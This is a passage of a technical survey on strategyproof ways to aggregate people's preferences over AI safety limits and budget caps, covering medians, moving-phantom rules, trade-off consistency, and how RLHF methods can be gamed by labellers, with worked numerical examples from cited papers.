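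An organiser could instead ask for the sum of the two ceilings and the difference between them. The sums are 140, 60, 140 and 140, with a median of 140. The differences, medical minus security, are 40, −40, −40 and −40, with a median of −40. The medians give (50, 90), the best point. This rule is also strategyproof if everyone's loss is Euclidean distance, because rotating the axes doesn't change distances. For the same reason, its worst case is no better, since groups whose preferred points are rotated in the same way do just as badly under it.

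Jia, in a preprint, proves that no anonymous strategyproof rule without chance has a lower worst-case ratio than the coordinatewise median, for three or more people and any number of bounds. The main step is a *rigidity theorem*, which considers anonymous, strategyproof rules with three further properties:

- If everybody reports the same point, the rule adopts it.
- If everybody's report shifts by the same amounts, the outcome shifts with them.
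- While the others' reports stay fixed, one person can move the outcome only a limited distance.

Every such rule applies an order-statistic rule along each of several fixed perpendicular axes and never selects the lowest or highest report. The axes may be the original bounds or combinations of them, such as their sum and difference.

Suppose some anonymous rule had a lower ratio than the median. Jia shows how to turn it into a rule with all three properties without raising the ratio, so the new rule must be one of these order-statistic rules. For example, it might pick the second-lowest of seven reports on a single scale. Picking the second-highest has the same worst-case ratio, because reversing the scale turns one rule into the other. The median lies between these two reports, so its total distance is never greater than the larger of their totals. The median's ratio is therefore no higher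 than theirs. With several axes, the argument reverses each axis in turn.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that everyone's loss is exactly the Euclidean distance, so everyone cares equally about every bound, and that the scales have no ends, unlike a scale from 0 to 100. The result is in a preprint, so it deserves more caution than an established theorem. Jia discloses using ChatGPT to help develop and check parts of the proofs, and takes responsibility for them.

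Rules based on sums and differences are no longer truthful if people care more about some bounds than others. Suppose the other reports fix the sum of two ceilings at 100, but one user can set the difference anywhere from −20 to 60. This user wants (70, 70) and gets (50, 50) by reporting honestly. If they care mostly about the first ceiling, which covers medical answers, they can report (90, 50) and get (70, 30). Under separate medians they would have no reason to lie.

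Dropping anonymity can lower the ratio in a small group. Add to the three people above a fourth, who wants 50 for every ceiling. The reports on each bound are now 0, 0, 50 and 100, so taking the lower middle report gives (0, 0, 0). The total distance there is 386.6, compared with 259.8 at (50, 50, 50), a ratio of about 1.49. Always taking the higher middle report fixes this case but gives the same ratio of 1.49 when each report x is replaced by 100 − x. Jia proves that if the organiser names one of the four people beforehand and counts their report twice, the ratio never exceeds √2, about 1.41, for any number of bounds.

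This advantage shrinks as the group grows. Jia proves that in large groups, even rules that treat some people differently from others can't do noticeably better than the worst case for the coordinatewise median. Giving one person, such as the chair, a double vote might help a four-person panel but would not help a survey of thousands.

### The geometric median

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total Euclidean distance to the reports. For the three people who each want one field, it is (33.3, 33.3, 33.3). El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as a tug-of-war in which everyone pulls the outcome towards their report with the same force, regardless of distance. The outcome settles where the forces cancel. A minority can't move it arbitrarily far, which is why engineers use it to combine data from computers they don't fully trust.

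But people can still gain by misreporting. Suppose three people want medical and security ceilings of (0, 0), (0, 40) and (100, 20). The geometric median is (11.5, 20), which is 23.1 from the second person's ideal of (0, 40). If that person reports (0, 60) instead, the outcome moves to (17.0, 25.5), which is 22.4 from their ideal. Exaggerating helps them because it changes the direction in which their report pulls the outcome, though not the strength of the pull.

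In a similar example, El-Mhamdi and colleagues place one participant infinitely far away. Another participant who reports honestly then gets an outcome about 1.15 times as far from their peak as their best lie would give them. They also prove that no fixed factor limits this gain in every group. The worst cases occur when the other reports fall almost on a line. The outcomes that one more person can reach then form a very flat ellipse, and an honest report can lead to a point on it much farther from that person's peak than the nearest point is.

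Lying could escalate from one person to the next. The best lie moves a report closer to the line along which the others disagree most, so the reports cluster more tightly around that line and give the next person an even stronger reason to lie. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a group could end up ignoring every question except the most polarised one.

The proofs do establish a weaker guarantee, which assumes that everyone else's report is an independent draw from the same distribution. A rule is *asymptotically α-strategyproof* if, in a large enough group, honesty almost certainly leaves nobody more than about 1 + α times as far from their peak as their best lie would. If α is 0, the rule is *asymptotically strategyproof*. Such a rule still allows small gains from lying, and even large ones in unlikely groups.

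The size of α depends on how unevenly the other people's pulls resist a small move of the outcome in different directions. Let Λ be the strongest resistance divided by the weakest. Then α is at least

(1 + Λ) / (2√Λ) − 1.

If resistance is the same in every direction, α is 0. If Λ is 4, the guarantee allows a gain by a factor of at least 1.25. The proof assumes at least five bounds and a smooth distribution of reports. It therefore doesn't cover a panel of seven people or a company whose staff coordinate their reports.

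Differing priorities weaken the guarantee further. If someone cares five times as much about the most polarised bound, where the outcome is also easiest to move, this multiplies Λ by 25 in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' two-bound calculation. A Λ of 4 becomes 100, and the permitted gain from lying rises from a factor of 1.25 to 5.05. The people with the strongest feelings about the most divisive bound thus have the most to gain from lying.

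The organiser can stretch or shrink the scales before computing the geometric median, so that pulls on polarised bounds count for less. With the right adjustment, the rule is asymptotically strategyproof for a person with given priorities, but someone with other priorities needs a different adjustment. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether the right adjustment always exists and how to compute it. The coordinatewise median needs no such adjustment, because no one can gain by misreporting, whatever weight they give to each bound.

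### Caps that share a fixed total

Suppose an AI agent may spend $100 a day, and three people must divide this among caps on software, advertising and travel. A developer wants (0, 50, 50), a user wants (50, 50, 0) and an affected person wants (90, 0, 10). The medians are 50, 50 and 10, which add up to 110.

Scaling the medians down so that they add up to 100 can reward lies. Suppose two people report (50, 50, 0) and (0, 50, 50), and a third wants (30, 0, 70). If everyone reports honestly, the medians are 30, 50 and 50, which scale down to caps of 23.1, 38.5 and 38.5. The gaps between these caps and the ones the third person wants add up to 76.9. If the third person reports (50, 0, 50) instead, every cap becomes 33.3 and the gaps add up to only 73.3.

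In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) found a truthful repair called *moving phantoms*. For n people, the organiser uses n + 1 phantom votes, the same ones for every cap. The phantoms all start at 0 and rise on a schedule fixed in advance. At each moment, each cap is the median of the n reports for that cap and the n + 1 phantoms. The caps therefore start at 0 and rise with the phantoms, and the organiser stops when the caps add up to the total.

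One schedule keeps the phantoms evenly spaced. For the developer, the user and the affected person, the phantoms stop at 0, 20, 40 and 60. The software cap is the median of 0, 50, 90 and these four phantoms, which is 40. The advertising cap is also 40 and the travel cap is 20, so the caps add up to 100.

Freeman and colleagues prove that lying doesn't help if each person's loss is the sum of their gaps, even though the phantoms' final positions depend on the reports. With a single bound, such dependence can reward lying. The proof splits the effect of a lie into two stages. In the first, the phantoms stay still, and by the usual median argument the lie can only move caps away from the liar's peak, say by $12 in total. In the second, the phantoms move until the caps add up to $100 again. The first stage put the total off by at most $12, so the second moves the caps by at most $12 and can at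 best cancel the loss the lie added in the first.

The argument fails if people care more about some caps than others. With honest reports and evenly spaced phantoms, the developer gets a travel cap of 20 but wants 50. By reporting (0, 0, 100), the developer can change the caps from (40, 40, 20) to (50, 25, 25). The gaps between the caps and what the developer wants then add up to 100 instead of 80, but the travel cap rises to 25, which is closer to 50. The lie helps the developer if it cares more than five times as much about travel as about each of the other caps. Separate medians still give people with such priorities no reason to lie, but they can't guarantee that the caps add up to a fixed total.

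Freeman and colleagues also describe a game that leads to the same caps. Each person may give up to one credit to each cap, and the organiser divides the money in proportion to the credits. In equilibrium, people give a full credit to each cap they think is too low and nothing to each cap they think is too high. At (40, 40, 20), the developer gives credits to advertising and travel, the user to software and advertising, and the affected person only to software. Software and advertising therefore get 2 credits each and travel gets 1, which again gives caps of 40, 40 and 20. As with Burkov's rule for a single bound, people who report honestly get the result that perfect strategists would have reached by voting strategically under a simpler rule.

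A second schedule raises the phantoms one at a time, each from 0 to the full total before the next one starts. It produces caps of 45, 45 and 10, and the three people's gaps add up to 200, compared with 220 under evenly spaced phantoms. Freeman and colleagues prove that this rule always minimises the sum of the gaps and is the only efficient moving-phantom rule.

However, it gives minorities very little. If 100 people want all the money to go to software and 99 want it all to go to travel, software gets everything. Evenly spaced phantoms are *proportional*, which means that when each person wants all the money to go to a single cap, each cap's share of the money equals its share of supporters. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Brandt and colleagues that no truthful rule, with or without moving phantoms, is both efficient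 and proportional.

Cembrano and colleagues calculate what proportionality costs. They measure each person's benefit by the amount of money spent as that person wants, which for each cap is the smaller of the cap and the person's report. Their new moving-phantom rule, UtilProp, is proportional. With n people and m caps, the highest possible total benefit is never more than

n / (2√n − 1) or (√m + 1) / 2

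times the benefit under UtilProp, whichever is smaller. No proportional rule has a better worst-case ratio in terms of either n or m, even if it isn't truthful. For seven people and three caps, the two numbers are 1.63 and 1.37, so the limit is 1.37. With two caps the second number is 1.21, the same figure that Aziz and colleagues found for proportional fairness on one bound. Dividing a fixed sum between two caps amounts to choosing one number.

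For every possible set of reports, UtilProp also gives at least as much total benefit as any other proportional moving-phantom rule. An organiser who wants truthful reports, proportional results and high total benefit therefore has little reason to choose an older rule. But the limit grows with the number of caps, reaching 3 for 25 caps if the group is large enough.

An organiser might instead want the caps to stay close to the average of the reports. Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2022), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees*, add up the differences between each cap and the average report for it. With two caps and $100 to divide, evenly spaced phantoms keep this sum to at most $50, and no truthful rule can guarantee less. For example, if two people report (100, 0) and (50, 50), the average is (75, 25) but the rule gives (50, 50), so the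 differences add up to $50. With three caps, their best rule keeps the sum to about $67, practically the lowest limit possible for a moving-phantom rule. With many caps, the worst case for their rules approaches $200, the largest difference possible.

*Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) asks whether moving phantoms are the only reasonable truthful rules. Cembrano and colleagues report that researchers have since found others that treat all people alike and all caps alike. None of these is proportional. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) builds on both of Freeman and colleagues' schedules to handle budgets that come in whole units, which would suit a cap on the number of actions an agent may take.

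Proportionality is a weak requirement because it applies only when each person wants all the money in a single place. Cembrano and colleagues also study a stronger requirement, under which the organiser must be able to divide the money into equal personal shares, with each share going only to caps that its owner doesn't consider too high. They prove that no truthful rule that treats all caps alike can meet this stronger requirement.

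### Trade-offs that contradict each other

A group may also vote on how to weigh one harm against another. *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) gives an environmental example in which each voter states how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as using a gallon of gasoline, and also compares clearing a unit of forest with each of these harms.

| | Forest in gallons of gasoline | Gasoline in bags of trash | Forest in bags of trash |
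|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each voter's numbers are consistent because the first two multiply to give the third, but the medians are inconsistent because 200 times 2 is 400, which is not the third median. A group that compared dangerous answers, needless refusals and privacy breaches in this way could run into the same contradiction. Its policy might then rank two systems differently depending on which of the three numbers an engineer used.

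Conitzer and colleagues propose choosing the consistent set of trade-offs that differs least from the votes. Adding up the plain differences gives 200, 1.5 and 300, but this result depends on the units. Measuring forest in units 10,000 times smaller changes the trade-off between gasoline and trash from 1.5 to 2, even though that trade-off doesn't involve forest.

They therefore prefer to add up differences between logarithms, so that doubling a number counts as the same change whatever its size and the choice of units has no effect. In this example, though, the logarithmic rule produces a tie between lowering the first median to 150, lowering the second to 1.5 and raising the third to 400, so the organiser also needs a way to break ties.

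These repairs can also bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose that Voter 1 cares mostly about the trade-off between gasoline and trash, and wants it to be 2. Under the rule that adds up plain differences, an honest report gives a trade-off of 1.5. If Voter 1 instead reports 200, 2 and 400, those become the medians, and the rule adopts them because they are consistent.

The organiser could instead hold votes on only two of the trade-offs and calculate the third. Separate medians are then strategyproof for people with separable preferences over those two. But the result depends on which two the organiser chooses. Voting on the first two makes a unit of forest as bad as 400 bags of trash, while voting directly on the third makes it as bad as 300. The ends and width of a range raise the same difficulty, since on a logarithmic scale the first two trade-offs add up to the third.

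## Models trained on people's comparisons: theorems and tests on preference data

In the examples so far, everyone reports a number, but people can also shape a model's behaviour by comparing its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people called labellers see two answers to the same request and pick one, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they pick. A labeller can try to pull the model towards their own preferences by picking an answer they like less.

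### How RLHF combines preferences

The developer usually starts by fitting a *reward model*, a program that gives every answer a score. The standard assumption is that someone whose own scores for two answers are r₀ and r₁ picks the first with probability

e^r₀ / (e^r₀ + e^r₁).

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means the person picks each answer half the time, a gap of 1 means they pick the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The developer then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers.

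Developers usually pool the choices and ignore who made them. Suppose four of the seven people always pick the fuller of two medical answers and three always pick the more cautious one. The fuller answer wins 57% of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.29 higher, as if everyone had the same slight preference for it. If the developer then trains the AI to maximize this score, everyone gets the fuller answer.

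With more than two answers, pooling people's comparisons can also reward lying. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) cite a finding by Siththaranjan and co-authors that standard RLHF implicitly ranks answers by the Borda count. Under that rule, people can help their favourite by falsely ranking its closest rival last, as in the example with 23 voters.

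To study such lies, theorists describe each answer by a list of *features*, such as how much detail it gives and how strongly it warns the reader. A labeller's benefit from an answer is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the weight that labeller gives it. Someone with weights of 2 for detail and −1 for warnings gains 2 from each extra unit of detail and loses 1 from each extra unit of warning. Labellers never state their weights, but the developer can estimate them from enough choices. A labeller can therefore report false weights by choosing as someone with those weights would.

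### How one labeller can gain

Some newer methods estimate each labeller's weights separately and choose the answer with the highest total benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example with two labellers to show that this rewards lying. The first labeller cares only about the first feature, and the second only about the other, so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The model can give answer A, with features (1/2, 1/2), or B, with features (3/4, 0).

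| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller's true benefit | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second labeller's true benefit | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
| First labeller's benefit if weights were (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total with that false report | 1/2 | 3/4 |

With honest reports, A wins and the first labeller's benefit is 1/2. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature by reporting (1, −1), B wins and their benefit rises to 3/4. The second labeller's benefit falls from 1/2 to 0.

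The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method meant to protect the labeller who benefits least. Suppose the second labeller's weights are (1/2, 1/2). With honest reports, the method picks answer A, because A gives both labellers 1/2 while B gives the second only 3/8. If the first labeller instead reports (1, −1), A appears to give the first labeller nothing, so the method switches to B and the second labeller, whom it should protect, gets 3/8 instead of 1/2.

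One liar can do far more damage in a larger group. This example applies a general construction from Kleine Buening and colleagues to eleven labellers. Ten put a weight of 1 on the first feature, and the eleventh puts a weight of 1 on the second. Answer A has 0.99 of the first feature and nothing else. Answer B has 0.01 of the second feature and almost 1 of a third feature, which nobody cares about. The true totals are 9.9 for A and 0.01 for B. If weights can be as large as 10, the eleventh labeller can report a weight of 10 on the third feature. This raises B's reported total to almost 10, so B wins. The group loses about 99.9% of the possible benefit, and the eleventh labeller gains 0.01.

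A developer could block this lie by scaling each person's weights to length 1, because the eleventh labeller could then add at most 1 to B's total. But scaling doesn't stop the lie in the two-person example, where the false report becomes (0.71, −0.71) and B still wins by 0.53 to 0.5.

### Averaging moral preferences

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how averaging people's weights affects a minority. The Moral Machine was an online project that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Other researchers had proposed estimating each person's weights from such answers and having the car follow the average. Feffer and colleagues considered a population of two groups, each made up of people with identical preferences, and asked how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree.

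They found that even with honest reports, the minority wins less than its share of the disputes, and wins fewer as the groups' preferences move further apart. Suppose 70% of people have weights of (1, 0), 30% have weights of (0, 1), and every combination of the two features comes up equally often in the dilemmas. The average weights are (0.7, 0.3), and the minority wins 26% of disputes. If the minority's weights pointed 150 degrees away from the majority's, so that the groups wanted almost opposite things, it would win only 12.5%.

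When both groups report strategically, there may be no stable outcome, because one group can always gain by changing its report. Feffer and colleagues prove that when a stable outcome exists, the majority's preference prevails wherever the groups disagree. In the example with weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the majority can report about (0.90, −0.43). If the minority still reports (0, 1), the average is (0.63, 0), which ranks every pair of options as the majority does. The minority can't counter this, since it already puts as much weight as it can on the second feature.

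Feffer and colleagues discuss two kinds of alternative, random dictatorship and median-based rules. A random dictatorship adopts the favourite outcome of one randomly drawn participant, so the minority here wins 30% of disputes. The coordinatewise median ends the gaming but doesn't help the minority, who were losing from it. Because 70% of the weights are identical, the median equals the majority's weights and the minority wins none of the disputes.

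### The 1/k result

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers and no restriction on their preferences, every truthful method can fall to 1/k of the highest total benefit. More comparisons don't help, because the problem remains even if the developer knows everyone's weights exactly.

The proof treats each answer as a candidate in an election. If a training method is truthful, the voting rule it produces is also truthful. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a truthful rule that doesn't use randomness either always follows one fixed labeller or chooses between only two fixed answers.

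- Suppose it obeys the first of seven labellers. Answer A is worth 1 to this labeller and nothing to the others. Answer B is worth 0.99 to this labeller and 1 to each of the others. The method picks A, for a total of 1, when B would have given 6.99.
- Suppose it chooses between two fixed answers. If both are worth almost nothing to everyone and a third is worth 1 to everyone, the method misses almost the entire benefit.

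Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the argument to methods that use chance. Suppose each of the seven has a favourite worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all seven share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Random dictatorship always picks one person's favourite, for a total value of 1, while the shared second choice would give 6.93.

As written, this part of the proof covers only lotteries over dictatorships and two-answer votes, but other lotteries are also truthful. For example, the developer could draw one labeller and flip a coin between that person's top two answers. Nobody gains by lying, and the expected total in the last example is 3.97, more than half the best. But if everyone has two private favourites and the shared answer comes third, the total under this rule is again about a seventh of the best.

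With k people, random dictatorship achieves on average at least 1/k of the best possible total value, provided no answer has negative value for anyone. If there are seven people, each has a one-in-seven chance of getting their favourite answer, which is worth at least as much to them as the answer with the best total. Each person's expected value is therefore at least a seventh of what they would get from that best answer, and adding these up gives at least a seventh of the best total.

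The 1/k result is consistent with the median's perfect ratio for total distance on a single bound, because that ratio depends on single-peaked preferences and equal stakes. A method for choosing among arbitrary answers can't assume either, so it needs some other restriction to do better.

### A median of learned weights

The restriction that Kleine Buening and colleagues choose concerns what the model can do. Consider all the ways a developer could train a model to answer, and work out the average amount of each feature that each would produce. They assume that these averages form a box, so that any available amount of one feature can go with any available amount of the others. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps:

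1. Give each labeller a fixed set of n comparisons, and estimate their weights from the choices by maximum likelihood (the MLE in the name).
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights the labeller reported. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
3. Take one set of weights from each labeller's region and compute the coordinatewise median. Repeat this for every possible selection, which gives a set of possible medians.
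4. For each way of training the model, find its benefit under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the way of training for which this worst case is best.

Steps 4 and 5 make the method pessimistic, to guard against a model that looks good only because of errors in the estimates. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) had shown in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that training on plain maximum-likelihood estimates can fail where a pessimistic version does better.

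To see why the box matters, suppose first that the developer knows all the weights exactly and that each feature can range from −1 to 1. The method maximises

m₁z₁ + … + m_d z_d,

where the m's are the median weights and the z's are the amounts of the d features. Since the z's can vary independently, the best choice is z = 1 wherever the median is positive and z = −1 wherever it is negative. The size of the median makes no difference. Its sign shows whether most labellers want more or less of the feature, so the method amounts to a separate majority vote on each one. A labeller who wants more of a feature can't do better than vote for more, and exaggerating the weight changes nothing.

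Without the box, a labeller can gain by lying under the median rule. Take answers A and B from the two-person example, but with three labellers whose weights are (1, 0.6), (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.4). The medians are 1 and 0.4, which give A a score of 0.7 and B a score of 0.75, so B wins. The first labeller prefers A, which is worth 0.8 to them compared with 0.75 for B. They can get more of the second feature by understating how much they care about the first. If they report (0.5, 0.6), the first median falls to 0.5 and A wins by 0.45 to 0.375.

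The box also removes much of the conflict between labellers. In the two-person example, a box that includes A and B must also include an answer with features (3/4, 1/2), which gives each labeller as much as they could get. But real models often face trade-offs, such as between an answer's length and its completeness.

The theorem doesn't cover a vote on the seven people's medical ceiling either. Under linear benefits, everyone wants as much or as little of each feature as possible, while a person with a peak of 60 wants a moderate amount. We could describe that person by adding the square of the level x as a second feature, since

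−(x − 60)² = 120x − x² − 3,600

is linear in x and x². But these two features don't form a box. If the average level is 60, for example, the average square must be between 3,600 and 6,000, and if the average level is 0, the average square must be 0.

### The gain that remains

The developer has to estimate the weights, which gives labellers a small reason to lie. Suppose a labeller's weight on warnings is 0.1 and the estimate could be off by 0.2. The estimate may then be negative, and the method would count the labeller as wanting fewer warnings. The labeller can make this mistake less likely by always picking the answer with more warnings, even when they prefer the other one for different reasons. But the estimate is likely to have the wrong sign only when the weight is small, meaning the labeller cares little about that feature, so they can't gain much by lying.

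Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, nobody can gain more than a constant times

κ√(d/n),

leaving out a logarithmic term. Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each person makes. The number κ is large if a labeller's comparisons reveal little about some of the ways in which the model might end up answering. Usually theorists only need the data to cover the best way of answering. Here the data must cover all of them, because a lie could push the model towards any of them. Labellers can't affect κ, since the developer chooses which answers they compare.

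Making four times as many comparisons halves this limit on the gain. If the comparisons vary every feature equally and independently, κ grows like √d, so doubling the number of features requires four times as many comparisons per person to keep the same limit. The constant can also be large because strong preferences are hard to measure. Someone who always picks the same way reveals little about how much they care. In the proof, raising the highest score a labeller might give an answer from 1 to 5 multiplies the estimation error by about 30, which would take nearly 900 times as many comparisons to offset.

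### What happens to total benefit

Kleine Buening and colleagues also limit how far the average benefit can fall below the best possible. Leaving out logarithmic terms, the shortfall is at most a constant times

√(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n),

where κ* is like κ but concerns only the best way of answering. The first part comes from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as more people join. The second comes from estimation error. Because it includes a factor of k, each labeller must make more comparisons as the group grows. If a group expands from 10 people to 100, each person needs 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second part the same, so the group needs 1,000 times as many in total. The method may do better than this in practice, since the formula gives only an upper limit.

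The proof of the first part assumes that people's weights are independent draws from one distribution without heavy tails. It concludes that the median then approaches the mean, which isn't true of every such distribution.

Suppose 60% of people have a weight of +0.1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of −1. The median is +0.1, so the method sets the feature to +1. Each person in the majority gains 0.1 and each person in the minority loses 1, for an average of −0.34. Setting the feature to −1 would have given an average of +0.34, which is 0.68 higher. Adding people in the same proportions or collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce this gap.

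These weights are bounded, so they meet the assumption. The mistake in the proof is the claim that half the group is unlikely to lie well above the mean. In this population, 60% of people lie 0.44 above it. The argument works if the population's median and mean coincide, as they do when weights are spread symmetrically around the mean. On a box, the loss vanishes whenever the median and the mean have the same sign on every feature, since only the sign affects the result. If the minority's weight were −0.1 instead of −1, the mean would be +0.02 and the median would give the right choice.

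To rely on this guarantee, a developer therefore needs to know that no minority feels much more strongly than the majority. This is often in dispute for safety limits, as with the affected people who fear serious harm from medical answers.

The evidence for the method is mathematical. An early version of the paper has no experiments in its main text, and Kleine Buening and colleagues mention none in the abstract of the version they published at the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

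### Voting by issue

A developer can avoid the box assumption by letting people vote on choices between answers instead of on features. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) calls this *voting by issues*. Each issue is a request with two possible answers, and the organiser uses the weights each person reports to work out how that person would vote. A rule fixed in advance turns the votes on each issue into the probability of giving each answer. The rule must follow a unanimous vote, and an extra vote for an answer must never make that answer less likely.

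Nobody gains by lying, because a person's total benefit is a sum over the issues, and an honest vote gives them the best available result on each one. In the two-person example, the first labeller votes for B and the second for A. Since each answer gets one vote, the model might give each one half the time. If the first labeller reports (1, −1), their vote still goes to B and the result stays the same.

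The organiser can choose a different rule for each issue. For example, the fuller answer might need six of the seven votes on a question about lethal doses, but only four on a question about headaches. These thresholds have the same effect as phantom votes on a ceiling. The scheme also works for a person with a peak of 60, who can vote for level 60 over both level 80 and level 40.

A deployed model can't look up a separate vote for every request, so Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to fit the results into a single model. They define a model's *impact* as the average, over all the requests it will receive, of

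α(p − 1/2),

where α is the difference in features between the two answers and p is the probability that the model gives the first. The impact is the amount of each feature that the model delivers, compared with choosing by coin flip. Multiplying it by a person's weights gives that person's average benefit, so two models with the same impact are equally good for everyone.

The possible impacts form a convex set with flat sides. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each impact inside this set has a single setting of the model's parameters that produces it. An organiser can come as close as they like to an impact on the edge of the set. The organiser can therefore hold the votes, work out their combined impact and build one model that delivers it.

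The single model matches everyone's average benefit, but it may not follow the votes on each issue. Suppose a model receives three requests equally often, each with two possible answers. One answer gives a unit more detail on the first request, a unit more warning on the second, and a unit more of both on the third. Anna's weights are 2 for detail and −1 for warnings, and Ben's are −1 and 2. They disagree about the first two requests, so the vote makes the model choose either answer with equal probability. On the third, both gain 1 from the answer with more detail and warning, so the vote makes the model always give it.

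| Request | Chance of the answer with more, by vote | Chance in the single model |
|---|---|---|
| More detail | 50% | 68% |
| More warning | 50% | 68% |
| More of both | 100% | 82% |

Both versions give Anna and Ben an average benefit of 1/6. But 18% of the time, the single model gives the answer they both reject, and it makes up for this on the other two requests. This may be acceptable for matters of style, but not if the rejected answer gives instructions for a poison, because no benefit elsewhere makes up for crossing a limit that everybody wants. In that case, the vote would have to set a hard rule outside the trained model.

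### Random dictatorship and ordinary RLHF

Random dictatorship is the special case of voting by issue in which an answer's probability equals its share of the votes. Each person's expected benefit is the same whether the organiser draws one person for all requests or a new person for each. The organiser can give some people a higher chance of being drawn, as long as the chances don't depend on what people report.

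Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's choices, reproduces this rule and is strategyproof if three conditions hold. Labellers must judge the same mix of requests that the model later receives, each labeller must provide the same share of the labels on every request, and labellers must always pick the answer they prefer, with no randomness.

This result is compatible with the manipulations above because Kleine Buening and colleagues studied methods that add up the estimated strength of people's preferences, while pooled RLHF here only counts choices. But the result breaks down easily, because real labellers are inconsistent. Someone with a mild preference might honestly pick an answer 60% of the time. If one of seven labellers picks it every time instead, its share of the pooled choices on that request rises by almost 6 percentage points. The result also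 requires the model to keep answering with the probabilities it learned. If a developer then trains the model for the highest score, this randomness disappears and labellers can again gain by exaggerating.

In the population with weights of +0.1 and −1, random dictatorship sets the feature to +1 with probability 60% and to −1 with probability 40%. The average benefit is −0.07, compared with −0.34 under the median and +0.34 under the best possible outcome. Random dictatorship does better than the median here because the minority sometimes gets its way.

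Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can still lose nearly everything in other populations. For any fixed chances of drawing each person, some preferences make it achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total. This is worse than the 1/k above because they measure benefit against a coin flip, so some people's benefit can be negative and cancel out others' gains. The loss is small when people's weights are close to the average, and its upper limit grows with their typical distance from that average.

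### Limits on harm

An organiser may care more about protecting individuals than about truthfulness. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to find the model with the highest total benefit among those that keep everyone's benefit above a chosen floor. The solution is the same as maximising a weighted total that gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor.

In the earlier 60–40 population, a feature level of 0 represents a coin flip. Total benefit is highest at a level of −1, where each member of the majority loses 0.1. If the organiser lets nobody lose more than 0.05, the level can go down only to −0.5, and the average benefit is 0.17, half the maximum. If nobody may lose anything, the level has to stay at 0 and nobody gains.

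Floors bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose one member of the majority reports a weight of +1 instead of +0.1. At a level of −0.5, this person appears to lose 0.5, so the organiser must raise the level to −0.05 to respect the floor. This cuts the person's true loss from 0.05 to 0.005 and leaves the rest of the group worse off. One person can do this in a group of any size. An organiser who wants floors therefore needs outside evidence of how badly an outcome would hurt people, as with weights for unequal stakes.

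Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several floors, including the benefit each person would get under random dictatorship. This floor has the same weakness, because both it and the measured benefit depend on what people report.

### Tests on four sets of preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues compared these rules using people's choices about who should receive a donated kidney, which organisations should receive donated food, whom a self-driving car should spare (from the Moral Machine), and which answers a language model should give. They described the options in each dataset with 5 to 20 features and estimated how much weight each participant gave each feature. They then calculated how much each participant would benefit under four rules: maximising total benefit, pooled RLHF, random dictatorship with equal chances, and maximising total benefit subject to a floor.

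The data on language models come from Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons made by annotators. Wojtowicz and colleagues used data from 2,387 annotators and reduced their answers to 15 features. When they assumed that people choose with almost no randomness, each of the first three rules, including random dictatorship, left some annotators worse off than a coin flip would. Adding a floor removed losses beyond the permitted level, but the average benefit fell as the floor rose. Most of this drop came from protecting a small number of annotators, which greatly reduced the benefit to everyone else.

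Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best total in the four datasets, so the extreme cases in the theorem did not arise. The loss was smaller where people agreed more. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the majority's and the minority's share of the votes, averaged across choices, so 1 means everyone agrees and 0 means an even split. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features were good but differed in how much they cared, while in the Moral Machine and Community Alignment data they also disagreed about which were good. When people's choices were nearly consistent, random dictatorship also spread benefits more evenly than the other rules.

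This is useful evidence about how much is lost by using a truthful rule, and a reason to doubt that the worst cases are typical. But the participants weren't trying to influence a real system, so the data can't show whether they would answer honestly if they were. The calculations also treat the estimated weights as people's true preferences, and depend on the 15 features capturing what annotators care about in an answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that 15 are enough in practice. They also note that the guarantees hold only approximately if training changes how the model represents answers.

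The four datasets give even less evidence about the three groups who might set a bound together. An annotator comparing two chatbot answers may have little at stake, whereas a developer's revenue or a stranger's safety may depend on the bound. The median and random dictatorship lose most when a minority is strongly affected.

### Whether honest training needs payments

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that payments are necessary for truthful reporting. They imagine a company that trains one model for several clients with different preferences. The company maximises the clients' total reported benefit, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Sun and colleagues show that under most circumstances a client can gain by misreporting, and they design payments that remove the incentive.

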